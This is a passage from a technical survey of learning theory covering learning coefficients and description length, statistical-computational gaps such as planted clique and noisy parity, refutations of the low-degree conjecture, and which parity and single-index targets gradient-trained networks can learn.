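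If the region contains all weights whose excess loss is at most ε, its volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε gets smaller, where λ is called the learning coefficient. For a single weight w with excess loss w², the region has a width of 2√ε, so λ is ½. If the excess loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is ¼. With n examples, describing the model more finely than an error of about 1/n takes more bits than it saves, so the model part takes about λ log₂ n bits. For a million examples, that is about 10 bits in the first case and 5 in the second.

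Urdshals and colleagues prove that some two-part code exceeds the ideal code, which uses the true probabilities, by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a constant,

where m is a whole number that also depends on the shape of the region. For a model with d weights in which each setting gives different predictions, λ is d/2. For neural networks it can be much smaller. The proof assumes independent examples from a source that the model can represent exactly.

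The same coefficient appears in the prequential area. Watanabe showed that the excess loss of a Bayesian learner after n examples is about λ/n. Summing this over all examples gives λ log n again, so under these assumptions doubling the data adds about λ bits. In the scaling laws for text, the part of the loss that depends on the amount of data falls more slowly, like n^(−0.28). The formula of Finzi and colleagues then implies that, with unlimited computing, epiplexity grows like n^0.72, so doubling the data multiplies it by about 1.65. If the fit is right, language models are still far from the regime that the theorem describes.

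Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and many checkpoints saved during training. At each checkpoint they estimated the coefficient near the trained weights, then rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated coefficient reached that loss increase with less rounding. The relation was linear over a large range of training, with an R² of 0.98, but the fit excludes checkpoints outside that range. They warn that the estimates are sensitive to the estimation settings and probably differ from the true values. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines the same local coefficient for models that predict one sequence from another.

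These code lengths are relative to the architecture by design. A function is simple if it fills a large volume of that network's weight space, so the same function may have a longer code under a different network.

### Does the number describe the data or the learner?

The prequential estimate also depends on the optimizer. Suppose a second network reads the data from the invented example with a lower learning rate. Its losses are 10, 9, 7, 5 and 4.3, with the same final loss of 4. The area is 15,300 bits instead of 10,700, although the data are the same and the final network predicts them equally well. The search for the shortest two-part code partly answers this objection because it would discard the slower run, but it can only choose among runs that somebody has tried.

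Finzi and colleagues list their use of one architecture and one training method among the sources of error. They believe that in most cases these errors are small and would not reverse the order of two datasets with clearly different values. Their own experiment with rule 54 shows that there can be exceptions. They compared networks that predict the final row directly with looped networks that write out the intermediate rows. On small computing budgets, the direct networks gave shorter codes, and the measured epiplexity rose as these networks learned more of the shapes and collisions. Above a certain budget, the looped networks suddenly gave shorter codes, probably because they had learned to apply the rule step by step, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. Whether rule 54 has much more structure than rule 15 therefore depends on the kind of network and its budget.

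The ranking of datasets also depends somewhat on the estimation method. Finzi and colleagues compared prequential and requential values on their automata, both kinds of task with missing inputs, and the natural data. The two methods mostly ranked the datasets in the same order, especially within each group, but Finzi and colleagues caution that the rankings may differ on other data.

Scores at the bottom of the scale are the most reliable. No fast learner of any design can find structure in the output of a secure pseudorandom generator with a random seed. Low scores are less reliable for data that a few lines of code describe completely, such as the output of Rule 54, because these data score low only with learners that find that code.

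Text ranks above images both with requential coding on small networks and in the extrapolation from scaling laws, and Qiu and colleagues also find far more learnable structure in text than in images. But these results come from transformers, and the gap depends on how the data are presented to the network, since a learned image vocabulary narrows it. An architecture built for images might narrow it further. The evidence for the ranking of the Pile's domains is weaker, because it comes from one size of network, and Su and colleagues leave other architectures to future work.

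The measured structure also depends on the network's earlier training. A network already trained on English will start with a low loss on English text, so the area above its final loss will be small. The area may be much larger for a language it has never been trained on. EpiSelect recalculates the value of each domain throughout training because the tokens the network has already processed affect how much it can still learn from the next ones.

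## Hidden structure that data reveal but no known fast algorithm finds

Ciphers and pseudorandom generators are designed to hide their patterns. Statisticians have found that patterns can also be hard to find in simple random models that nobody designed for that purpose. An observer with unlimited computing power can find the pattern once it reaches a certain strength, but every known polynomial-time algorithm needs a much stronger one. The range of strengths in between is called a statistical-computational gap.

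### The planted clique

A random graph has n = 1,000,000 nodes, and a fair coin toss for every pair decides whether an edge joins them. Someone then picks k nodes at random and adds all the missing edges between them, which makes them a clique, a set of nodes that are all joined to each other. The observer sees only the finished graph and has to name the k nodes.

In a random graph of a million nodes, where each pair is joined with probability 1/2, a set of 40 nodes is a clique by accident with probability 2⁻⁷⁸⁰, because it contains 780 pairs. There are about 10¹⁹² such sets, so the expected number of accidental cliques is about 2 × 10⁻⁴³. An observer who checks every set of 40 nodes will therefore find the planted clique and almost certainly no other. The survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) gives the statistical threshold for large graphs as 2 log₂ n, or about 40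 here, although the largest accidental cliques in a graph of this size have about 33 nodes. The search takes n^(O(log n)) steps, and n^(log₂ n) is about 10¹²⁰ here.

A fast observer can count each node's neighbors. An ordinary node has about 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500, and belonging to the clique adds about k/2. If k is 10,000, the clique nodes have about 5,000 extra neighbors, which gives them the highest counts. If k is 1,000, they have only about 500 extra, and about 160,000 ordinary nodes have more neighbors than a typical clique node.

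The spectral method combines the evidence from all the edges. The observer writes the graph as a matrix with 1 for an edge, −1 for a missing edge and 0 on the diagonal, and computes the largest eigenvalue, which is the largest factor by which the matrix scales a vector without turning it. For pure noise it is about 2√n = 2,000. A clique of k = 1,500 nodes produces a separate eigenvalue of about k + n/k = 2,167, and its eigenvector is largest on the clique nodes. As k falls to √n = 1,000, this eigenvalue falls to the noise value, and the leading eigenvector no longer identifies the clique.

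An observer can lower the limit a little by guessing some of the clique's members. The rest of the clique lies among the common neighbors of any two members, and two nodes have about 250,000 common neighbors. The limit in that smaller graph is 500 nodes, so an observer who tries all 5 × 10¹¹ pairs can find a clique somewhat larger than 500. Guessing four nodes lowers the limit to 250, but there are 4 × 10²² sets to try. Lowering the limit to any fixed fraction of √n takes a fixed number of guesses, and so polynomial time. Lowering it to 40 nodes would mean guessing about ten members, with some 10⁵³ sets to try. Wein also describes a message-passing algorithm that reaches √(n/e), about 607 nodes, in nearly linear time. Decades of work have not produced a polynomial-time algorithm for cliques much smaller than √n.

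### A spike in a noisy matrix

The same gap appears with numerical data. Let Y = λuuᵀ + W, where W is a symmetric n × n matrix of random noise with variance 1, u is a hidden vector of length 1, and λ is the signal strength. As with the clique, the largest eigenvalue of Y reveals u once λ exceeds √n.

Now suppose that only ℓ entries of u are nonzero, each ±1/√ℓ, with ℓ well below √n. Finding u is then a form of sparse principal component analysis. Every nonzero entry of the signal matrix has size λ/ℓ, so the observer can look for entries that stand out, which works once λ is a little larger than ℓ. An unlimited observer can try every choice of ℓ positions and signs and sum the corresponding entries. The noise partly cancels in these sums, so λ only has to be of the order of √ℓ.

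*Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) uses the example ℓ = n^0.4 and λ = n^0.3. This signal is above the statistical threshold, n^0.2, but below the n^0.4 that known fast algorithms need. For n = 100,000, the statistical threshold is 10, known fast algorithms need 100, and the eigenvalue method needs 316. These figures leave out logarithmic factors, which are not small at this size.

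In another version, the observer sees N samples of n quantities, and the data vary more along one hidden direction, with variance 1 + β instead of 1. Only k of the quantities contribute to that direction. If N = n, the observer can detect the direction from the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix when β exceeds 1. Below 1, the time taken by the best known algorithms jumps to about exp(k²/n), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and grows smoothly with k. For n = 1,000,000, k²/n is 1 at k = 1,000 and 100 at k = 10,000.

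### Noisy parity

A secret string s has n bits. Each example consists of n random bits and a label, the exclusive-or of the bits at the positions where s has a 1. Noise flips the label with probability 10%. The learner has to find s.

Such a label carries at most 0.53 bits about the secret, so a 1,000-bit secret needs at least about 1,900 examples. A learner that can try all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ secrets and keep the one with the fewest errors needs only slightly more. Without noise, every example is a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination can find the secret by adding equations together to cancel one unknown at a time. This takes a little over 1,000 examples and about a billion steps.

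Adding noisy equations also adds their errors. The sum of two is wrong 18% of the time, and the sum of m is right with probability ½ + ½ × 0.8ᵐ. Elimination produces sums of hundreds of equations, and for m = 500 the excess over ½ is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹. If the learner instead picked 1,000 examples at a time, it would take about 2¹⁵² attempts to get a set whose labels are all correct.

Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a better method in 2000. For this secret, the learner can split the 1,000 bits into eight blocks of 125 and collect about 2¹²⁸ examples. Many pairs of examples agree on the whole first block, and adding such a pair cancels all 125 bits at once. After seven rounds only the last block is left, and each remaining equation is a sum of just 128 examples, so its label still has a faint bias that the learner can average out. For long secrets the number of steps grows like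 2^(O(n/log n)), which is barely less than exponential. If no fast algorithm exists, noisy parity provides one-way functions. (Parities of only a few of the bits are easier, and neural networks can learn some of them.)

### Reductions and statistical queries

A proof that any of these problems has no fast algorithm would show that P differs from NP. Researchers therefore look for weaker kinds of evidence.

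A reduction is a fast procedure that turns instances of one problem into instances of another. In 2013 Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet used one to show that a fast algorithm for a form of sparse principal component analysis would also solve the planted clique problem in its hard range. So if no fast algorithm, known or unknown, solves planted clique in that range, none solves this form of sparse principal component analysis either. Such reductions are difficult to construct because the procedure must output random instances with the right distribution. Hsieh and colleagues mention that nobody has reduced even the problem of refuting random 4-SAT formulas to that of refuting random 3-SAT formulas.

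Other evidence concerns restricted kinds of algorithm. In Michael Kearns's statistical query model, the learner chooses a function of an example and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average instead of seeing individual examples. An adversary may shift that average by up to τ. The usual analysis of gradient descent fits this model.

Such a learner provably fails on parities. When labels are written as ±1, different secrets produce uncorrelated labels, so the squares of a query's correlations with all 2ⁿ possible labelings add up to at most 1. Therefore, at most 1/τ² secrets can shift the answer by more than τ. With n = 1000 and τ = 0.001, a query can rule out at most a million of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ secrets.

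The proof needs no conjecture, but it also applies to parities without noise, which Gaussian elimination solves. Elimination is not subject to the bound because it works with individual equations. Statistical queries also give the wrong threshold for some other problems. According to Wein, they need quadratically more constraints than known fast algorithms do to find a planted solution to certain constraint problems.

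### The low-degree method

The best test for an observer with unlimited computing power is to calculate the likelihood ratio L(Y) = P(Y)/Q(Y) and report a pattern when it is large. Here P(Y) is the probability of the data Y with a planted pattern, and Q(Y) is their probability under pure noise. For the planted clique, L is the number of k-node cliques in the graph divided by the number expected by chance. With k = 40, L is zero for almost every random graph and at least 5 × 10⁴² for a graph with a planted clique. Computing L requires counting the graph's 40-node cliques.

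The low-degree method replaces L with polynomials in the data. If an edge is 1 and a missing edge is −1, the sum of all these values is a polynomial of degree 1. Multiplying the three values in each triangle and adding up the products gives a polynomial of degree 3. The degree-D advantage is the largest value that any polynomial f of degree at most D attains for

(E_P[f] − E_Q[f]) / √Var_Q[f],

the shift in its average due to the pattern, relative to its random variation without the pattern. When Q consists of independent fair coin tosses, the squared advantage has a simple formula. For every nonempty set of at most D edges, take the average of the product of their values under P, square it, and add up the squares.

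Suppose each node joins the clique independently with probability k/n. For a set of edges that touches v nodes, the product is 1 when all v nodes are in the clique and averages zero otherwise, so its overall average is (k/n)ᵛ. Each of the about n²/2 single edges has an average of (k/n)², and the squares of these averages add up to k⁴/(2n²). The table lists the contributions for a million nodes.

| Edge sets | Formula | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
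|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single edges | k⁴/(2n²) | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Triangles | k⁶/(6n³) | 0.0000002 | 0.17 | 170,000 |
| All six edges among four nodes | k⁸/(24n⁴) | 0.0000000004 | 0.04 | 4 million |

The contribution of a shape with v nodes is proportional to (k²/n)ᵛ, so every shape becomes useful at k = √n. For smaller cliques, each larger shape contributes less, but there are far more of them, and for k = 100 their number outweighs their weakness at about 21 nodes. The exact result, as Wein states it, is that polynomials fail up to a degree of nearly (log n)² if k grows like a power of n below √n.

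Researchers usually use polynomials of degree slightly above log n as a stand-in for polynomial-time algorithms, because such polynomials can approximate the spectral method. Suppose a matrix has a million eigenvalues between −1 and 1, and the signal adds one at 1.1. The 146th power of 1.1 is larger than the sum of the 146th powers of all the other eigenvalues, and the sum over all the eigenvalues is a degree-146 polynomial in the matrix entries. The power needed grows like log n.

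If the advantage is bounded, the average of a polynomial of the given degree cannot shift between the two cases by an amount that is large compared with the polynomial's variation. The bound alone does not rule out distinguishing the cases by some other feature of the polynomial's values. Hsieh and colleagues partly rule this out by proving that, for symmetric random matrices with added noise, no count of a fixed, small subgraph can distinguish the cases once the advantage is small enough. The argument that *all* fast algorithms fail rests on experience. Wein lists dozens of problems, including planted clique, sparse principal component analysis and community detection, for which the low-degree threshold agrees with the best known algorithms.

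### The overlap gap property

A different kind of evidence comes from the geometry of the solutions, and it arose in work on random graphs with nothing planted in them. A simple procedure for finding a clique keeps adding any node connected to all the nodes chosen so far. Each addition roughly halves the number of candidates, so in a graph of a million nodes the procedure stops at about 20. As the graph grows, the biggest cliques approach twice the size of those the procedure finds. Richard Karp asked in 1976 whether a fast algorithm can do noticeably better, and nobody has found one.

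David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan studied large sets of nodes with no edges between them in sparse random graphs. They found that two such sets, if both are above a certain size, share either many nodes or few, never an intermediate number. An algorithm whose output changes only slightly when a few edges change therefore cannot reliably find sets of that size. If a random graph's edges were replaced a few at a time until the whole graph was new, the algorithm's solution would change in small steps from the original to an unrelated one, and at some point it would share an intermediate number of nodes with the original. The argument covers many low-degree polynomials and local methods, but not algorithms whose output can change greatly when a few edges change.

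The overlap gap property alone is a poor predictor of whether a problem is hard. Shortest paths in random graphs have an overlap gap but are easy to find. A version of the property for planted patterns puts the threshold for finding a hidden clique at about n^(2/3) nodes. In a graph of a million nodes, that is 10,000, ten times the size fast algorithms need. The threshold is correct for a local search that moves between sets of k nodes, where k is the clique size, but researchers can fix that search by letting it use larger sets.

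### Where the low-degree predictions fail

Based on experience with low-degree polynomials, Samuel Hopkins conjectured in his 2018 thesis that if their advantage stays bounded at degrees somewhat above log n, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably detect the pattern. The conjecture applies when the noise distribution has independent entries, relabeling the nodes does not change the planted distribution, and a small fixed share of the entries is resampled at random. A stronger version matches degree D with a running time of about n^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

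The conjecture requires noise to rule out algorithms like Gaussian elimination. Wein describes another example, from *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021), in which the observer must find a vector of ±1 entries hidden in a random d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space. Low-degree polynomials need d well below √n, but an algorithm that looks for short vectors in a lattice succeeds up to d = n − 1. For n = 10,000, the lattice algorithm works in up to 9,999 dimensions, while low-degree polynomials need far fewer than 100. A tiny amount of noise makes the lattice algorithm fail. The same work points out that the usual planted clique problem does not meet the noise condition either, so Hopkins's conjecture never covered it directly.

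*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refutes the stronger version with an example that meets all three conditions. The example encodes a polynomial over a finite field in a graph and then shuffles the nodes. The advantage is exactly zero up to a degree close to n, which under the conjecture should mean nearly exponential running time. But an algorithm can guess the roughly log n nodes that reveal the encoding and then recover the polynomial with a decoder that tolerates noise. That takes n^(O(log n)) steps, about the same as the search for a small clique. The paper leaves the polynomial-time version of the conjecture open.

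*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026), a July preprint, disproves that version too. In its construction, every node gets a hidden point, and a random rule computes each edge from the points of its two nodes. For any fixed power of log n, the construction can be set up so that every set of up to that many edges looks exactly like coin tosses, so the advantage is again zero.

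1. Pick about log n nodes as anchors, up to a constant factor, and √n other nodes.
2. For each of the other nodes, list its edges to the anchors as bits, along with the products of small groups of these bits.
3. Check by Gaussian elimination whether one of the lists is a sum of others, modulo 2.

In a random graph the lists are almost certainly independent. In the planted graph, each list consists of values of low-degree polynomials at the node's hidden point, and there are too few such polynomials for all the lists to be independent. This dependence survives the resampling because there are so few anchors that enough nodes keep all their anchor edges. Elimination, which noise was supposed to disable, therefore detects the pattern in time proportional to the size of the graph. Mao used ChatGPT models to help develop the proofs and reports checking each one independently.

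Two further exceptions fall outside the conjecture's conditions. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) constructs noisy exclusive-or equations that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve, although low-degree predictions suggest they are exponentially hard. These equations lack the symmetry the conjecture requires. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) gives a problem whose noise entries are not independent. Hsieh and colleagues prove a positive result for plain bit strings. If reordering the bits never changes the distribution, and the low-degree advantage vanishes when the degree is a large enough multiple of log n, then even an observer with unlimited computing power cannot detect the pattern after noise is added.

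Mao concludes that a repaired conjecture must exclude algebraic structure that survives noise, and how to do so naturally is an open problem. Researchers still use the low-degree method. *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* (October 2026), for example, uses it and cites Mao's refutation. The counterexamples are elaborate constructions, and none gives a faster algorithm for planted clique or sparse principal component analysis. But because of them, a low-degree bound for a new problem is weaker evidence of hardness when the data might contain hidden algebraic structure.

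### Does the structure exist for a fast observer?

A planted clique of 40 nodes shortens the graph's description by 142 bits, because naming the nodes takes 638 bits and the description can then leave out the 780 edges between them. A fast receiver can decode this description, but a fast sender would have to find the clique first. Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy therefore exclude the clique. If finding the clique is as hard as it seems, coin tosses remain nearly the best model of the graph for a fast observer, as they are for the output of a pseudorandom generator.

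However, the clique is less well hidden than a generator's seed. A 100-node clique adds about 2,500 edges, which is 0.7% of the standard deviation of the total number of edges, so a test that counts edges has an advantage of about 0.3%. This advantage shrinks only in proportion to k²/n, so it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

In noisy parity, as with a cipher key that a sender reuses, a fast program can have the secret built in, so the random bits of an example contain 0.53 bits of usable information about its label. No known fast learner can find that program, even with as many examples as it has time to read. For some other problems, more data do help. If each noisy equation involves only three of n unknowns, an unlimited observer can detect a planted solution from a number of equations proportional to n, while known fast algorithms need about n^1.5. For a million unknowns,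 that is about a billion equations instead of a few million.

A fast observer may also be able to detect a pattern without being able to locate it. Suppose 10,000 of a million nodes form a community in which pairs have an edge 53% of the time instead of 50%. The graph then has 1.5 million extra edges, over four standard deviations, so counting edges is enough to detect the community. But each member has only 300 extra neighbors, less than one standard deviation, and the community's eigenvalue of 600 is below the spectral threshold of 1,000. Wein reports that the low-degree thresholds for detecting and locating dense communities of this kind can differ, and that both match the best known algorithms.

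## Which hidden structure gradient-trained networks find

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, misses some patterns that other fast algorithms find. Suppose each example consists of 50 random bits, written as +1 or −1, and a label that is the product of three of them (their parity, or exclusive-or). The learner must find which of the 19,600 possible triples determines the label. If the labels contain no errors, each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong triples, so 20 examples leave 0.02 wrong triples on average. A program can test every triple against all 20 examples with fewer than 400,000 checks.

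In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained neural networks on this problem with new examples at every step. For a long time the networks did no better than guessing, and then their error dropped suddenly. In tests with two to four relevant bits out of 10 to 30, many kinds of network reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps.

### What the first gradient contains

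Suppose a neuron adds up the 50 bits, each with weight 1, and outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds 7, or zero if it doesn't. The neuron is active when at least 29 bits are +1, which happens in 16% of examples. If training adjusts the weights to make the output correlate with the label, gradient descent changes each bit's weight in proportion to the average of label × bit, counting inactive examples as zero.

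For a relevant bit, label × bit equals the product of the other two relevant bits. When most of the bits are +1, any two of them agree slightly more often than they differ, so this product averages about 0.005. For an irrelevant bit, label × bit is a product of four bits and averages about −0.0002. A single example contributes 1, −1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the noise in an average over 100 examples is eight times the 0.005 signal. The noise shrinks to the size of the signal at about 6,600 examples, and picking out the three relevant bits fairly reliably takes about 100,000.

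The signal gets weaker as the parity involves more bits. For k relevant bits out of n, where k is even, Barak and colleagues calculate a signal of order n^(−(k−1)/2) in a neuron with a threshold of zero. Finding the bits this way takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proves that a larger network can make up for imprecise gradients. A single neuron can identify the relevant bits from one gradient if the gradient is precise enough, while a network with on the order of n^(k−1) hidden units can do so with an error tolerance that does not shrink as n grows.

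### Slow progress and a sudden drop

The sudden drop does not seem to come from the network wandering at random until it happens on the answer. Random search would be most likely to succeed at the very start, but Barak and colleagues saw no success near the start in a million runs. Runs from the same initial weights also took similar amounts of time, even though they used different examples.

Barak and colleagues explain the delay with a simplified network that divides the input into three blocks, each with one relevant bit, and multiplies the weighted sums of the blocks. With exact gradients, the irrelevant weights do not move, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all weights start at 1, each relevant weight w satisfies dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

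| t | Relevant weight | Accuracy with 51 bits | Accuracy with 30,003 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 52.6% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 98% | 50.0% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 100% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100% | 66% |
| 0.998 | 500 | 100% | 100% |

With 30,003 bits, the other 10,000 weights in each block add noise with a standard deviation of 100, which hides the relevant weight until it is nearly that large. The weight grows throughout training, but accuracy improves only at the end. Barak and colleagues prove that the fraction of training time this network spends with an error of at least 49% approaches 1 as the number of bits grows.

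They found similar growth in ordinary networks by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This number distinguished a network that was slowly learning a parity from one that was training on noise, while both losses were flat. A measure of structure based on the loss curve would score both networks zero if training stopped during the plateau.

### The information exponent

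A more general theory covers targets that depend on a single hidden direction. The input x has d independent, normally distributed coordinates, and the label y depends only on z = θ·x, where θ is an unknown vector of length 1. If a neuron's weight vector also has length 1, its overlap m with θ is about 1/√d at the start of training, or 0.03 for d = 1,000.

Any reasonable function of z can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another and begin, after the constant, with z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The target's information exponent p is the lowest degree in this sum, not counting the constant. The pull toward θ is proportional to m^(p−1), so at the start it is of order 1 for p = 1, 0.03 for p = 2 and 0.001 for p = 3.

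In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) defined this exponent using the derivatives of the loss at m = 0. They proved that online gradient descent, which uses each example once, needs about d examples if p is 1 or 2 and about d^(p−1) if p is higher, up to logarithmic factors.

The target y = z³ is easy to learn because the average of y·z is 3, so its information exponent is 1. For y = z³ − 3z, that average is 0 and the degree-2 term is also missing, so the exponent is 3. With d = 1,000, subtracting 3z raises the number of examples needed from about a thousand to about a million. The network uses almost all of the million to reach a noticeable overlap with the hidden direction, and then needs only about a thousand more.

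### Leap complexity

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to targets that depend on a few hidden variables. When the inputs are random bits, the target can be written as a sum of products of bits. In a given order, each product may introduce bits that no earlier product contained. The leap complexity is the largest number of new bits that any product introduces, in the order that minimizes this number.

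The target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has a leap of 1, since each term adds one bit. The product z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone has a leap of 4, and the parity of three bits has a leap of 3. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, apart from rare choices of coefficients, online gradient descent needs about d^(L−1) steps to learn a target with leap L, and never fewer than about d. For d = 100, that is on the order of 100 steps for the four-term sum and a million for the single product. The network can learn the sum one bit at a time, starting with z₁ and then using the term z₁z₂ to find z₂, but it has to find all four bits of the product at once. Adding z₁z₂ to the product lowers the leap to 2 and the estimate to about 100 steps.

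They tested the idea on a target with d = 100 whose terms add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits. The loss fell in steps separated by plateaus as the network learned one term after another. They proved a version of the conjecture only for two-layer networks trained with a modified procedure on some targets with normally distributed inputs.

### Training on the same examples twice

Abbe and colleagues also conjectured that reusing examples would reduce the number needed only to about d^(L/2). Two groups disproved this in 2024. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues trained a network on y = z³ − 3z with 5,000 input coordinates and batches of 15,000 examples. Two steps on the same batch gave a clear overlap with the hidden direction, but a network given a fresh batch at each step learned nothing.

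*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) explains the effect with one neuron whose weights start at zero. The first step adds a multiple of y·x to the weights. When training reuses the example, the neuron's input contains y times the squared length of x, so the slope of its response depends on the label. The second update therefore contains terms such as y²·x and y³·x. A fresh example would be nearly at right angles to the old one, so these terms would be almost absent. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y·z is 0 but the average of y³·z is 324, so cubing the label lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1.

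The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) introduced it and showed that it is at most 2 for every polynomial. It is exactly 2 for even polynomials, because z and −z have the same label, so no function of the label correlates with z. For y = z²e^(−z²) it is 4. If the exponent is s, statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from averages over examples, need about d^(s/2) examples, or about d if that is larger. The table gives orders of magnitude for d = 1,000, without constants or logarithmic factors.

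| Target | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Unlimited observer | Best statistical-query algorithm | Online gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | 1 | 10³ | 10³ | 10³ |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | 10³ | 10³ | 10⁶ |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |

For the second target, the gap between an unlimited observer and online gradient descent comes entirely from the training procedure. Lee and colleagues prove that a form of gradient descent that reuses examples learns any polynomial target from about d of them, up to logarithmic factors. For the third target, their guarantee still requires about 10⁹ examples.

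Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, closed the rest of this gap with a gradient-based method that perturbs the weights during training. It needs about d^(s/2) examples for every generative exponent s above 1. In simulations with the target z²e^(−z²), the number of examples grew roughly like d², as predicted. The researchers designed the method for this kind of target, so the result doesn't establish how many examples ordinary training needs.

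*The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the generative exponent to several hidden directions. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds large gaps when the labels are very noisy, even for targets where the generative exponent predicts none.

### Curricula and written steps

Changing the examples can also make a parity learnable. If 10% of the bits are −1 instead of half, a three-bit parity has the label −1 mostly when exactly one relevant bit is −1. Among examples with that label, each relevant bit is −1 about 34% of the time and each irrelevant bit 10%. A few hundred examples are enough to see the difference. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) proves that when the training set mixes unbalanced and balanced inputs, a network that trains on the unbalanced ones first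 can learn parities that it cannot learn in the same number of steps if it sees the examples in random order.

The parity of all the input bits is much harder for gradient descent. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a network for this task whose loss has no misleading local minima. But from a point where the network has "halfway" learned the parity of n bits, every path that lowers the loss has order at least n/2, so the loss along it is almost flat at first.

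A network can avoid this difficulty if it learns to write out the running products x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, because each step involves only two values. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) uses a tree of two-bit parities instead, and proves that a simple transformer can learn any parity in one gradient update if the training data include the correct intermediate values.

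In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences that contained 50 bits and their parity. Some sequences also included the intermediate steps, in the form of a running product. When 25% of the sequences included these steps, the networks still did no better than chance after about ten million sequences if they always wrote the most probable symbol. After a switch to reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, accuracy soon rose to 100%.

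The networks had already learned the long method but rarely used it. Every long answer begins with x₁. A short answer is only the parity, which equals x₁ half the time. After writing x₁, continuing is therefore more probable than stopping only if p > (1 − p)/2, or p > 1/3. Tsilivis and colleagues found this threshold both in theory and in experiments.

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning keeps only the correct answers for further training, which here means all of the long answers and half of the short ones. Each round therefore doubles the odds of a long answer. Starting from p = 25%, one round raises p to 40%, which is above the threshold. Starting from 1%, it takes six rounds to pass the threshold.

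Other recent work varies where the steps come from. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), revealing one bit of the answer turns a three-bit parity into a two-bit one, which takes far fewer examples to learn. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), the model forms its own intermediate values and training adds one bit per phase, which worked substantially better than a curriculum that changed only the data. According to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), noisy parity also becomes tractable when the model sees the steps, although researchers believe it is hard to learn from the final answers alone.

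### Equal budgets, different noise

Suppose two learners each get a trillion steps to learn from 1,000-bit examples. One uses Gaussian elimination, and the other trains an ordinary network by gradient descent on the final labels. If each label is the error-free parity of all 1,000 bits, elimination finds the rule in about a billion steps. Theory predicts that the network will stay at chance, so a measure of structure based on its loss curve would find none, even though a one-line program can predict every label.

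Now suppose that the label is the parity of three unknown bits and is wrong 10% of the time. Elimination fails because of these errors, as in the noisy parity problem, but the averages that gradient descent uses shrink by only a fifth. By the same calculation as for 50 bits, a single neuron needs about 100 million examples, or roughly 10¹¹ steps, to find the three bits. Gradient descent can therefore find a pattern in labels that look random to a learner that uses elimination.

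The boundary also depends on the network. Kim and Suzuki cite a 2020 result by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showing that gradient descent on a specially constructed network can learn parities in polynomial time.

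## Natural latents and the ideal reasoners they assume

Two learners can predict the same data equally well but explain it with different concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one learner's concepts must be translatable into the other's. They prove a theorem about two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, with unlimited computing power.

### Alice's latent and Bob's

A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain data, such as a coin's bias. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observables, X₁ and X₂. Their models agree on the probability of every pair of values, a condition that Wentworth and Lorell call Agreement on Observables. Their latents, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob, may still be completely different, because models with identical predictions can have different internal structures, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine stressed.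 Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

Bob's latent does have to explain how the observables are related, a condition called mediation. A latent Λ mediates if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ].

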